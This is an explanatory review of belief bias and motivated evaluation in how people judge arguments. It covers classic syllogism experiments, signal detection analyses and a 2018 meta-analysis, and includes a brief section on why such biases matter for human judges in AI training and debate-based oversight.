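# Belief bias and motivated evaluation when people judge arguments

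## What are belief bias and motivated evaluation?

Belief bias is the tendency to judge whether a conclusion follows from an argument partly by whether the conclusion is believable. It can lead people to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is familiar and true, or to reject a valid one because its conclusion is absurd. Motivated evaluation is the related tendency to judge arguments more favorably when we want the conclusion to be true or already hold that position. A supporter of gun control who finds nearly every argument for it convincing and nearly every argument against it weak may be an example, although the arguments might differ in quality.

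Psychologists have mostly studied belief bias with short logic problems, and motivated evaluation with political and social disputes. In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) count belief bias among the most-studied biases in reasoning and say there are hundreds of studies of motivated reasoning. In both kinds of study, the judge is the person who has to decide which argument or answer is right. The judge's prior belief is what he or she thinks of the conclusion before reading the argument.

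### Validity, strength and truth

An argument gives one or more premises as reasons for a conclusion. Someone judging an argument may have to say whether the conclusion follows from the premises, how far the premises support it, or whether the conclusion is true. The same argument can rate well on one of these questions and badly on another.

An argument is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The premises need not be true in fact. *Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with the premises that every toaster is made of gold and that everything made of gold is a time-travel device. It follows that every toaster is a time-travel device. The premises and conclusion are false, but the argument is valid because anyone who granted the premises would have to grant the conclusion.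 A valid argument whose premises are also true is called sound, and its conclusion is always true. On the usual view, validity depends on form alone, so the argument would still be valid if it were about teapots instead of toasters.

Few everyday arguments meet this standard, and for most of them this is not a flaw. Someone who hears a car's engine running concludes that there is a person in the car. The car could be empty, so the argument is invalid, but it is still reasonable. Argument strength is the degree to which the reasons in an everyday argument support its conclusion. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, gives the example of arguing that a drug is safe because trials have found no side effects. This argument is much better with fifty thorough trials behind it than with a single sloppy one, although its structure is the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of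 Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) explains the contrast between validity and strength through possible situations. The conclusion of a valid argument holds in every situation in which the premises hold, while the conclusion of a good argument from past observations holds in a large share of them.

An argument's strength is also different from its persuasiveness. Social psychologists have often chosen strong and weak arguments for an experiment by first testing them on a group of people. Hahn objects that this test shows only which arguments the group found strong, not whether the group was right. This matters for any study of bias, because an experimenter cannot say that people underrate an argument without some idea of how good it is.

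Whether a conclusion is true does not depend on the quality of the argument for it. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so finding a flaw in the argument does not refute the conclusion. People judging an argument can also know from memory, independently of the argument, that its conclusion is true, which makes belief bias possible.

People seem to treat validity and strength as separate questions when an experimenter asks about them separately. *Two Kinds of Reasoning* describes an experiment in which participants judged the same set of arguments for deductive correctness (in effect, validity) and for strength. Under some conditions, they called argument A correct more often than argument B, but called B strong more often than A. If people judged arguments on a single scale, with correct arguments at the top and strong ones a little below, the order should have been the same for both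 questions.

### An invalid argument with a true conclusion

Research on belief bias relies heavily on syllogisms, short arguments in which two premises relate classes of things to one another. A well-known example goes back to Markovits and Nantel (1989), in *The belief-bias effect in the production and evaluation of logical conclusions*:

> All flowers have petals.
> All roses have petals.
> Therefore, all roses are flowers.

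Every line is true, or nearly so (the flowers of grasses have no petals to speak of), but the argument is invalid because its premises could be true while its conclusion is false. The first premise is that all flowers have petals, which leaves open whether other things have petals too. If roses were a kind of fungus with petals, both premises could still be true, but roses would not be flowers.

The flaw is easy to see when the same form of argument is applied to a different subject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the form is invalid with the argument that basketballs are round and the Earth is round, so the Earth is a basketball. This false conclusion prompts readers to look for the mistake, but nothing in the argument about roses does.

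The roses argument is also tempting because its conclusion is possible given the premises, though not necessary. A reader who tries to picture the premises will picture the ordinary world, where roses have petals and are flowers, so the conclusion holds. To find the counterexample, the reader has to imagine something they know to be false. Markovits and Nantel suggest that people first reason from the premises, more or less well, and then, if they are still uncertain, decide by what they know of the world. Some of their students had to write their own conclusions, and for premises of this type a fair number correctly wrote that the thing in question might or might not be a flower. Prior belief can settle the uncertainty that this answer leaves.

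To measure the effect of belief, Markovits and Nantel gave other students the same problem with a made-up word in place of "roses", so that the conclusion became "Pennes are flowers", a claim no one has a view about. They told the students to suppose that the premises were true and to use nothing else. On the two problems of this form (the other concerned cars, motors and oil), students who saw the familiar versions accepted the invalid conclusion about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for those who saw the made-up versions.

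The 43 per cent matters as much as the gap, because many people accept this form of argument even when no prior belief favours the conclusion. Perhaps they read "all flowers have petals" as if it also meant that everything with petals is a flower. So we cannot conclude that belief misled a person just because they accepted the roses argument, since belief bias is the difference in acceptance between matched problems.

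People who like the roses argument may also have noticed that its premises give its conclusion some support. Eva and Hartmann (2018) point out in *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity* that invalid forms of argument can give considerable support to their conclusions, depending on what else one knows. For someone who had never come across a rose, learning that roses have petals would be a good reason to guess that they are flowers, because few other things have petals. That person could sensibly call the argument "fairly strong", but this would be the wrong answer if the question were whether the conclusion follows.

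### How the biases differ

Belief bias can lead people to accept a conclusion that does not follow, as in the roses example, or to reject one that does. Another of Markovits and Nantel's problems has the premises that everything people smoke is good for the health and that people smoke cigarettes. It follows that cigarettes are good for the health, so someone who rejects that conclusion, given those premises, may be making the second mistake. Most later studies test every combination of valid or invalid arguments with believable or unbelievable conclusions, a design that the 1983 experiments of Evans and colleagues made standard.

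Trippas and colleagues consider belief bias notable because the beliefs that sway people in belief-bias problems, such as that roses are flowers, are not particularly important to them. Motivated evaluation, by definition, requires a conclusion that the judge wants or has taken a side on, so belief bias cannot simply be wishful thinking. It is harder to show motivated evaluation without belief bias, because people often believe the conclusions they want. Someone with firm views on the death penalty, for example, may judge an argument for their own side leniently because they believe its conclusion or because they want it to be true.

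The word "motivated" does not imply bad faith either. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, distinguish accuracy goals, which lead people to look for the correct conclusion, from partisan goals, which lead them to defend a conclusion they already hold. They argue that people mostly try to be fair-minded but fail because they do not notice how much their existing attitudes affect their judgment.

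Disconfirmation bias is spending more effort on refuting arguments for conclusions one rejects than arguments for conclusions one already favours. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, used one-premise arguments, such as that the death penalty should be abolished because it risks condemning innocent people. A judge who opposes the death penalty will probably accept this and read on. The same judge, on reading that an executed murderer cannot kill again, may stop to look for a rebuttal, such as that a life sentence achieves nearly as much. Even if the two arguments are equally flawed, the judge can end up rating the second as weaker because they looked for flaws only in that one.

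Edwards and Smith distinguished disconfirmation bias from belief bias in syllogisms. Most theories of deductive reasoning at the time treated belief bias as a shortcut people take when a problem is too hard, whereas disconfirmation bias appears with easy arguments and takes extra effort. The contrast is less sharp than they suggested, because according to one early theory of belief bias, people also accept believable conclusions with little thought and think harder about unbelievable ones. In their model, a conflict with a prior belief is enough to make people search their memory for counterarguments. Edwards and Smith left open whether people do this because they want to undermine the argument, so some disconfirmation bias may involve no motive.

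Confirmation bias, in its narrow sense, is the tendency to search for evidence that supports what one thinks and avoid evidence that might count against it. Many writers also use the term for bias in weighing evidence, which blurs a useful distinction. Taber and Lodge tested the two with separate tasks. In the search task, participants chose eight of sixteen hidden arguments to open from a board that named a source beside each row, and they knew which side each source was on. In the evaluation task, every participant rated the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against it. Giving a judge a balanced set of arguments therefore addresses bias in the search, but the judge can still read the opposing half more critically.

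Automation bias is undue trust in an answer because a machine produced it. It depends on the source of a claim, so it can affect a judge who has no opinion on the matter and has read no argument. It can also counteract the other biases. Belief bias may lead a judge to reject an AI system's sound correction, while automation bias may lead a judge who was right to accept the system's confident error. An experimenter who records only how often people agree with the machine will have trouble distinguishing a justified change of mind from deference.

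### Human verdicts in the training and checking of AI

These tendencies matter for artificial intelligence because developers use human verdicts to train and check their models. In training, people say which of a model's outputs they prefer, and the model is adjusted to produce more of what they preferred, so a consistent error in the verdicts becomes a consistent error in the training signal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made such errors a research topic, and its *Cognitive Science* agenda lists idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention and flawed reasoning among their likely causes. Judging is harder when the judge has less information than the model, as when the judge cannot tell from reading the model's code whether it will run. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people check the work of AI systems more capable than they are, and several ask people to judge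 arguments that machines have made. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Each system is meant to expose faults in the other's case, including faults the judge would have missed alone. In consultancy, a single AI system argues to the judge for an answer that experimenters have assigned, often at random, so on some questions it argues for a false answer with no opponent to object. Researchers have run both methods with human judges. In either method, the judge may well have an opinion about the answer before reading any arguments, and in a debate one of the two systems will then usually be arguing for the answer the judge already favours.

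## How often do people accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions?

Belief bias is easiest to measure when logic determines the right answer. The best-known measurements come from three experiments that Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) ran with students at Plymouth Polytechnic in England and reported in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. The students accepted about 70% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only about 10% of those with unbelievable conclusions.

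### Doubts about the early evidence

Psychologists had been reporting belief bias since the late 1920s, but much of the evidence was poor. Some early studies found only weak effects and included no significance tests. In others, people rated both the believability and the validity of arguments in the same session, so one rating could have influenced the other.

Revlin, Leirer and colleagues (1980) raised a more basic objection in *The belief-bias effect in formal reasoning*. They argued that people who seem to follow their prejudices may be reasoning correctly from premises they have misread. In one of their examples, the premises are that all Russians are Bolsheviks and that some Bolsheviks are undemocratic. It does not follow that some undemocratic people are Russian, because the undemocratic Bolsheviks might all come from elsewhere. But some readers may take the first premise to mean that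 all Bolsheviks are Russians, a misreading known as conversion, as they may also have done with the flowers and petals. The conclusion does follow from that reading, whatever they think of Russians.

Revlin and colleagues found some belief bias even when conversion could not explain it, but thought it was weak. Evans and colleagues suspected that this line of research had underestimated the bias. In one problem from an earlier study, people chose among five conclusions about Arabian sheiks and US governors. The experimenters treated "No Arabian sheiks are U.S. governors" as the believable answer and "Some Arabian sheiks are not U.S. governors" as the logical one. Both statements are true, so people could choose the logical answer without going against their beliefs.

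### The 1983 experiments

In the first experiment, 24 students each read four passages of about 80 words, written like articles on current affairs. The topics were police dogs, aid to poor countries, smoking, and wealth. Each passage contained two premises among other sentences, and the students had to say whether a particular conclusion followed. The instructions were to assume everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed.

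The arguments were either valid or invalid, and their conclusions either believable or unbelievable, which made four types of problem. The examples shown here are the versions about smoking. Each student judged one problem of each type, each on a different topic, so the acceptance rates cover all four topics.

| Type | Premises | Conclusion | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are inexpensive, but some addictive things are. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
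| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are inexpensive, but some cigarettes are. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are inexpensive, but some cigarettes are. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are inexpensive, but some addictive things are. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% |

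In the valid, believable argument, the conclusion follows because the inexpensive addictive things cannot be cigarettes if no cigarettes are inexpensive. The premises of the invalid, believable argument show that some cigarettes are not addictive, but its conclusion is about addictive things. If cigarettes were the only addictive things, both premises could be true and the conclusion would be false. Yet 22 of the 24 students accepted arguments of this type, the same number as accepted valid arguments with believable conclusions. Validity made a large difference to acceptance when the conclusion was unbelievable.

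Conversion cannot explain these results. "No cigarettes are inexpensive" means the same as "no inexpensive things are cigarettes", and "some" statements can also be reversed without changing their meaning, so a student who converted the premises would still reach the right answer. The design also controlled for "atmosphere", a proposed tendency to accept conclusions whose wording resembles that of the premises. When one premise begins with "no" and the other with "some", atmosphere favours a conclusion of the form "some are not". Every conclusion in the experiment had that form, so atmosphere could not have favoured believable conclusions over unbelievable ones.

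The second experiment tested whether the passages or the request for an explanation had caused the effect. Some of its 64 students saw only the two premises, some thought aloud, and some did not have to explain their answers. The results were much the same in every group. For the third experiment, Evans and colleagues rewrote the instructions to stress that students should answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically. They also added a form of syllogism with a different arrangement, because students could have spotted the valid arguments in the earlier problems by matching the position of the word "some". Students performed almost identically on the two forms.

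*Subjective Confidence and the Belief Bias Effect in Syllogistic Reasoning* (Quayle and Ball, 1997) reproduces the overall averages, shown in the last row below.

| Percentage accepted | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Experiment 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Experiment 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |
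| Overall | 89 | 56 | 71 | 10 |

Later papers often quote the result of the first experiment. For instance, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in the 1983 study accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 90 per cent of the time. In the other two experiments, which together had four times as many students, the rate was about two thirds, which is probably a better estimate for arguments of this kind. *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias* (Macchi, Poli and colleagues, 2019) attributes some of the errors to conflicting instructions, but the third experiment used stricter wording and found almost the same rate as the second.

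Put another way, students in the second experiment were right 87 per cent of the time when belief and logic pointed to the same answer and 48 per cent of the time when they conflicted. More recently, participants in *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?* scored 99 and 55 per cent on a six-problem test of the same kind. Since every answer is "yes" or "no", people did about as well as chance when belief and logic conflicted.

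### Starting from the premises or the conclusion

Evans and colleagues also noted whether each of the 48 students who thought aloud mentioned the premises or the conclusion first. On about 40 per cent of problems, the student mentioned the conclusion but no premise. On a little over a quarter, the student went from the conclusion to the premises. On about a quarter, the student went from the premises to the conclusion, which is the order a logic teacher would recommend.

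Students who started from the premises were less biased, but still accepted 54 per cent of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 73 per cent for those who mentioned only the conclusion and 78 per cent for those who began with the conclusion and then considered the premises. Considering the premises after the conclusion therefore did not reduce this error, but it did help with valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions. Students wrongly rejected 70 per cent of these when they mentioned only the conclusion, 48 per cent when they went on to the premises and 30 per cent when they started from the premises.

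In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Those who accepted one were hardly more likely than the rest to accept the other, so it would be a mistake to divide the students into logical and prejudiced ones. The students also chose their own approach, so we cannot tell from these figures whether making people start with the premises would help them. What people say about their reasoning may be a justification for a verdict they have already reached. Evans and colleagues thought this was true of some students but not all. Students who talked only about the conclusion tended to bring in more irrelevant information when logic and belief favoured different answers.

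Distrust of the premises was probably not the main reason students rejected valid arguments with false conclusions. Such an argument must have at least one false premise, so students might reject it for that reason even after being told to assume the premises. But if this were the main cause, the students whose recordings showed them working from the premises should have had the most trouble, and they accepted 70 per cent of these arguments.

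### Where belief matters more and less

All the invalid conclusions in the 1983 experiments were possible given the premises, though not necessary. Other invalid conclusions contradict their premises. For example, if no cigarettes are inexpensive and some addictive things are inexpensive, it cannot be true that all addictive things are cigarettes. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues (1992), in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, ran two experiments without the "possible but not necessary" problems, and belief no longer affected invalid arguments more than valid ones. Psychologists disagree about why belief usually affects invalid arguments more, and about whether the pattern reflects worse reasoning or just a greater readiness to say "yes".

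Roberts and Sykes (2003), in *Belief Bias and Relational Reasoning*, describe belief bias in syllogisms as particularly strong for invalid conclusions that are possible and smaller for other types. They tested arguments about order in time and position in space, with conclusions such as "Manchester is north of Bournemouth", and found the same major results as with comparable syllogisms. The overall size of the effect seemed to depend on how the experimenters presented the task, which nobody had reported for syllogisms and which existing theories could not easily explain. So there is no good reason to think that belief bias is confined to statements about "all", "some" and "no".

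The difficulty of an argument also affects belief bias. Lampinen and colleagues asked people to complete the sentence "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." by choosing whether seas are bigger or smaller than puddles. People did well on such problems, and their beliefs had no detectable effect on accuracy. The same study found a substantial effect with syllogisms. Stupple and Ball (2008), in *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*, also found more belief bias on complex syllogisms than on simple ones. People's beliefs probably distort their judgment least when they can easily see whether the conclusion follows.

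Studies disagree on whether belief bias also occurs when people draw their own conclusions. Barston (1986), in *An Investigation into Belief Biases in Reasoning*, found no belief bias when students constructed conclusions from material similar to that of the 1983 experiments. Morley, Evans and Handley, in *Belief bias and figural bias in syllogistic reasoning*, found it when people evaluated a conclusion but not when they produced one. But Markovits and Nantel found it in both tasks. It was significant for five of their eight problems when people produced conclusions, and for two of eight when they evaluated them. Barston suggested that production tasks may show the effect only when people's beliefs about the subject are more salient.

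### Accepting the believable or rejecting the unbelievable

The gap between 71 and 10 per cent could arise in two ways. People might accept invalid arguments too readily when they believe the conclusion, or they might accept many invalid arguments by default and become stricter when they disbelieve the conclusion. The 1983 experiments can't distinguish these explanations because they didn't include matched problems with neutral conclusions, such as the made-up versions that Markovits and Nantel used.

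Quayle and Ball asked 60 psychology students to judge arguments with believable conclusions ("some animals are not cats"), conclusions that were false by definition ("some kings are not men") and neutral conclusions ("some artists are not beekeepers").

| Percentage accepted | Believable | Neutral | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 72 | 80 | 63 |
| Invalid | 65 | 58 | 32 |
| Average | 68 | 69 | 48 |

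Averaged across valid and invalid arguments, students accepted believable and neutral conclusions equally often and unbelievable ones much less. Quayle and Ball concluded that belief bias is mainly a tendency to reject the unbelievable. Evans and Pollard had reached the same conclusion in 1990 after experiments with their own neutral statements. But students accepted believable conclusions slightly less often than neutral ones when the argument was valid and slightly more often when it was invalid, and these differences offset each other in the averages. Quayle and Ball tested only the averages and urged caution about the lack of a difference between believable and neutral conclusions. Their data are also consistent with a modest tendency to over-accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

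Markovits and Nantel's students showed this tendency more clearly. Besides the form of the roses argument, they judged a second invalid form, in which all unemployed people are poor, Rockefeller is not unemployed, and so Rockefeller is not poor. They accepted this second form about 47 per cent of the time when the conclusion was believable and 30 per cent when it concerned a made-up name. Unbelievable conclusions hardly affected their judgment of valid arguments. For the simplest valid form, used in the argument that cigarettes are good for the health, rejections rose only from 10 to 13 per cent. However, Markovits and Nantel never paired an invalid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, the combination for which Quayle and Ball found the largest drop in acceptance compared with neutral conclusions. Much of the disagreement between the studies may therefore come from the choice of problems.

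Evans, Handley and Harper (2001), in *Necessity, possibility and belief*, used a wider range of syllogisms, including types whose conclusions people rarely accept. In three experiments, people rejected unbelievable conclusions markedly more often than abstract or neutral ones on every kind of syllogism. There was also significant evidence that people accepted believable conclusions more often. Including the rarely accepted types may have helped reveal this, because acceptance has little room to rise when most people already accept the neutral version.

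By contrast, Lampinen and colleagues, who used nonsense words for their neutral problems, describe the tendency to accept believable conclusions as dominant and the tendency to reject unbelievable ones as weaker. They say this partly because people paid less attention to validity when the conclusion was believable. That is a different comparison from how often people accept believable conclusions relative to neutral ones.

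People probably both accept conclusions because they believe them and reject conclusions because they disbelieve them, in proportions that depend on the problems and on how strongly they hold the beliefs involved. In the 1983 materials, people rated the "true" conclusions near the top of a seven-point scale of believability, but the "false" ones only about a point below the middle, so belief may have increased acceptance more than disbelief increased rejection in those experiments. Quayle and Ball chose statements that no one who understood the words could believe, which made any effect of disbelief easier to detect.

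## Does belief impair reasoning or only lower the bar for acceptance?

In the 1983 experiments, validity raised acceptance by 46 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable, but by only 18 points when it was believable. For almost thirty years, most psychologists took this to mean that people reason better about conclusions they disbelieve, and proposed several theories to explain why. In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit argued that there was no such difference in reasoning to explain. In their view, people tell valid arguments from invalid ones equally well in both cases, but need less convincing when they believe the conclusion.

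The dispute is over whether belief reduces discriminability or only lowers the response criterion. Discriminability is how well a judge tells good arguments from bad ones, regardless of how readily the judge accepts arguments in general. The response criterion is how convincing an argument must seem before the judge accepts it. If a teacher passes nearly every essay, we cannot tell from the pass rate alone whether the teacher is bad at telling good essays from poor ones or is good at it but has low standards.

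### Theories in which belief changes the reasoning

In 1983, Evans and colleagues proposed selective scrutiny, the theory that people look at an argument's conclusion first. If they believe it, they accept it without checking the logic, and if they don't, they work through the premises. Validity should then have no effect on whether people accept believable conclusions. The first 1983 experiment found no effect, but the other two did, and Trippas (2013) points out in *Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias* that many later studies did too. People also spend longer on believable conclusions than on unbelievable ones, which is hard to explain if they accept the believable ones without checking the logic.

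Markovits and Nantel explained errors like the one about roses as misinterpreted necessity. In this theory, people check the logic first and turn to belief only if the premises leave them unsure, which happens when the premises allow the conclusion but do not force it. Belief should therefore affect these invalid arguments but not valid ones. When Newstead and colleagues removed the "possible but not necessary" problems, belief stopped affecting invalid arguments more than valid ones, which fits the theory. But the theory cannot easily explain why belief also had a large effect on valid arguments in the 1983 experiments.

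According to mental models theory, people imagine a situation in which the premises are true and check whether the conclusion holds in it. Suppose that no cigarettes are inexpensive and some addictive things are inexpensive. The easiest situation to imagine has expensive cigarettes that are not addictive and other things that are addictive and inexpensive, so it seems to follow that some cigarettes are not addictive. But the premises also allow every cigarette to be addictive, as long as some other addictive things are inexpensive, so the argument is invalid. The theory is that people look for a second situation only when they dislike the conclusion. They disbelieve that some cigarettes are not addictive, so they keep looking and find the counterexample. When the conclusion is that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which they believe, they stop at the first situation that fits.

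Three further experiments by Newstead and colleagues favoured the mental models theory over misinterpreted necessity. But Trippas cites evidence against it, including an eye-tracking study that contradicted the prediction that people would look longer at unbelievable conclusions, and research suggesting that people usually imagine only one situation per problem.

Selective processing theory takes account of that last finding. It holds that people imagine only one situation, but that belief affects which one they try to imagine. If the conclusion is believable, they look for a situation in which the premises and conclusion are all true. If it is unbelievable, they look for a counterexample, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. An invalid argument of the usual kind allows both situations, so people find whichever they look for, but a valid argument has no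 counterexample.

The table shows what each theory predicts for the four kinds of argument, assuming that people make no slips and that the invalid conclusions are possible but not necessary.

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective scrutiny | Accept without checking | Check and accept | Accept without checking | Check and reject |
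| Misinterpreted necessity | Accept on logic | Accept on logic | Unsure, accept on belief | Unsure, reject on belief |
| Mental models | Accept after one model | Find no counterexample, accept | Accept after one model | Find a counterexample, reject |
| Selective processing | Find a model that fits, accept | Find no counterexample, accept | Find a model that fits, accept | Find a counterexample, reject |
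| Accepted in 1983 | 89% | 56% | 71% | 10% |

All four theories predict that people will accept three kinds of argument and reject the fourth, so acceptance rates alone are a poor way to choose between them. One of the three kinds is valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, which students rejected almost half the time. To explain these rejections, supporters of mental models and selective processing added the assumption that people are generally reluctant to accept unbelievable conclusions, however their reasoning turns out. That reluctance might explain the whole belief bias effect by itself.

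### Separating discriminability from the criterion

Signal detection theory began in radar research, where an operator had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise. To explain it, Trippas uses the example of a doctor who looks for tumours on X-rays. A doctor who finds most of the tumours may be good at reading X-rays, or may just say "tumour" often. To tell which, we also need to know how often the doctor says "tumour" when there is none.

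When applied to arguments, signal detection theory assumes that each argument gives the judge an impression of how convincing it is. Valid arguments seem more convincing on average, but some invalid arguments seem more convincing than some valid ones. In the simplest version, the impressions from valid and invalid arguments form two bell curves of the same width. The judge accepts any argument that seems more convincing than a threshold, called the criterion. Accepting a valid argument is a hit, and accepting an invalid one is a false alarm.

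Discriminability, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. We can work it out from the acceptance rates:

> d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. It gives 0 for 50 per cent, 1 for 84 per cent, about 2 for 98 per cent and −1 for 16 per cent. A judge who accepts valid and invalid arguments equally often has a d' of 0. The position of the criterion, written c, comes from the same two numbers:

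> c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The value of c is negative for a lenient judge and positive for a strict one. Suppose someone has a d' of 1 for both believable and unbelievable conclusions but is lenient with the believable ones.

| | Accepts valid | Accepts invalid | Difference | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (believable) | 98% | 84% | 14 points | 2 − 1 = 1 | −1.5 |
| Strict (unbelievable) | 50% | 16% | 34 points | 0 − (−1) = 1 | 0.5 |

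Validity seems to matter more than twice as much for the unbelievable conclusions, although this person reasons equally well about both kinds. The criterion for believable conclusions is so lenient that the person accepts most of the invalid arguments, and the acceptance rate for valid ones cannot be much higher because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. The pattern that inspired the theories can therefore appear when belief has no effect on reasoning.

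*The neural correlates of belief bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) gives the acceptance rates from one of the 2010 experiments. When conclusions were believable, people accepted 86 per cent of valid arguments and 61 per cent of invalid ones. When conclusions were unbelievable, they accepted 68 and 32 per cent. The gap between valid and invalid arguments was therefore 25 points for believable conclusions and 36 for unbelievable ones, but sensitivity (d') was similar, at about 0.8 and 0.9.

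The first 1983 experiment fits less well. Its d' is 0 for believable conclusions, because students accepted valid and invalid arguments equally often, and about 1.3 for unbelievable ones. This apparently large difference in reasoning is based on only 24 students, nearly all of whom accepted the believable conclusions. When acceptance is near 100 per cent, a single answer changes z considerably. If one more student had accepted the valid argument with a believable conclusion and one fewer had accepted the invalid one, d' would have been almost 0.6.

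The two larger experiments from 1983 were further from this ceiling and had the same pattern. Their d' values are about 0.7 for believable and 1.4 for unbelievable conclusions in one, and 0.9 and 1.6 in the other. These figures favour the older theories, but they come from pooling the answers of people who may have had very different criteria. Trippas and colleagues give an example of two people who both have a d' of 1. The stricter one accepts 31 per cent of valid and 7 per cent of invalid arguments, and the more lenient one accepts 84 and 50 per cent. Pooling their answers lowers d' to 0.76. If people's criteria vary more for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, pooled data can show a difference in discriminability that no individual has.

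A similar weakness affects comparisons between people's accuracy when belief and logic agree and their accuracy when the two conflict. Rotello and Heit prove algebraically that this difference in accuracy always equals the difference in overall acceptance rates between believable and unbelievable conclusions. In the second 1983 experiment, both differences are about 39 percentage points. The difference in accuracy therefore shows that belief affected acceptance, but not that it affected people's ability to reason.

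Rotello and Heit also give an example in which participants' beliefs could not have played a part. Dube and colleagues told one group that 85 per cent of the abstract syllogisms they would judge were valid, and told another group that 15 per cent were. Both groups judged the same problems, half of them valid. If we treat the first group's conclusions as believable and the second group's as unbelievable, people were right 74 per cent of the time when "belief" and logic agreed and 44 per cent when they conflicted.

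### The dispute over the right model

The differences of 14 and 34 points may reflect equal or unequal reasoning, depending on how people reach their verdicts. In signal detection theory, arguments seem convincing to various degrees. In a threshold model, people either detect whether an argument is valid or guess. Suppose they detect the right answer with probability D, for valid and invalid arguments alike, and otherwise guess "valid" with probability g. They then accept valid arguments at a rate of D + (1 − D)g and invalid ones at (1 − D)g. The difference is D, however often they guess "valid". Under this model, the person in the example detected the answer 14 per cent of the time for believable conclusions and 34 per cent for unbelievable ones, so belief did impair reasoning.

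Acceptance rates cannot show which model is right, because both models fit the four percentages exactly. Dube and colleagues therefore asked people how confident they were in each verdict. Counting only the most confident acceptances gives the hits and false alarms of a very strict judge, and counting everything except the most confident rejections gives those of a very lenient one. A plot of hits against false alarms at each level of confidence is called a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. Signal detection theory predicts a curved ROC, whereas the simple threshold model predicts a straight line, because in that model a more lenient judge accepts equally many extra valid and invalid arguments.

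Dube and colleagues found curves, and the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay along much the same one, with the believable ones further towards the lenient end. Their model fitted the data about as well when they required discriminability to be the same for both kinds of conclusion, but significantly worse when they required the criterion to be the same. They concluded that belief bias is just a response bias, a change in people's readiness to say "valid".

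Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that the lines are straight for plain "valid" or "invalid" answers, which most studies had collected, even if confidence ratings produce a curve. Their own model, a more elaborate threshold model, fitted the older data significantly better than the signal detection model did, and the 2010 data somewhat better. According to their model, belief did affect how well people reasoned, in a way consistent with misinterpreted necessity. Dube and colleagues responded with simulations showing that the threshold model was more flexible. A flexible model can fit many patterns, including chance ones, so its closer fit was weaker evidence than it seemed.

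### What 22 studies show

In 2018 Trippas and colleagues returned to the question with a meta-analysis of every individual answer from 993 people in 22 studies. Their analysis avoided the pooling problem by allowing for differences between people, studies and forms of syllogism. They estimated discriminability at 0.62 for believable conclusions (95 per cent interval 0.46 to 0.78) and 0.67 for unbelievable ones (0.52 to 0.83). The two intervals largely overlap.

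They also reported a Bayes factor of 7.34 in favour of no difference, which means that a difference within 0.01 of zero was about seven times as probable after they had seen the data as before. This is fairly strong evidence against a large effect of belief on discriminability, but weaker evidence against a small one, because the result depends partly on how large a difference the analysis treated as possible at the outset. The 22 studies were also fairly similar. Two groups (Trippas and his co-workers, and Dube, Heit and Rotello) had run 21 of them, and 21 used syllogisms from the same set of 16 forms.

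The meta-analysis also tested whether the two bell curves have the same width, which the simple formula for d' requires. Dube and colleagues had found that the curve for valid arguments was wider. Trippas and colleagues found no clear difference. When they deliberately pooled people's answers, however, the curve for valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions appeared about a fifth wider, so the earlier finding was probably a product of pooling.

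In a further check, 125 people online were shown sets of two, three or four syllogisms. In some sets they had to pick the only valid syllogism, and in others the only invalid one. If the curves have the same width, people should do equally well at both tasks.

| Syllogisms in the set | Picked the valid one | Picked the invalid one | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 64% | 60% | 50% |
| Three | 43% | 43% | 33% |
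| Four | 38% | 34% | 25% |

The scores were similar, with a Bayes factor of about 70 in favor of no difference. The syllogisms were abstract, so their conclusions were neither believable nor unbelievable. The experiment therefore supports using d' but doesn't directly test the effect of belief. People did not do much better than chance, which shows how hard they find these problems.

### Lower standards or more convincing arguments?

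Belief could raise acceptance in two ways without changing discriminability. People might demand less of an argument when they believe its conclusion (a change in the criterion), or their belief might make the argument seem more convincing (a change in perceived strength).

In the standard model, lowering the criterion for acceptance has the same effect as making every argument seem more convincing by the same amount. In the earlier example, suppose the curve for invalid arguments is centred at 0, the curve for valid ones is centred at 1, and the strict criterion is at 1. Lowering the criterion to −1 raises acceptance of valid arguments from 50 to 98 per cent and of invalid ones from 16 to 84 per cent. Leaving the criterion at 1 and making every argument seem two standard deviations more convincing gives the same percentages, because they depend only on where the criterion lies relative to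 the curves. Trippas and colleagues therefore declined to say which of the two occurs.

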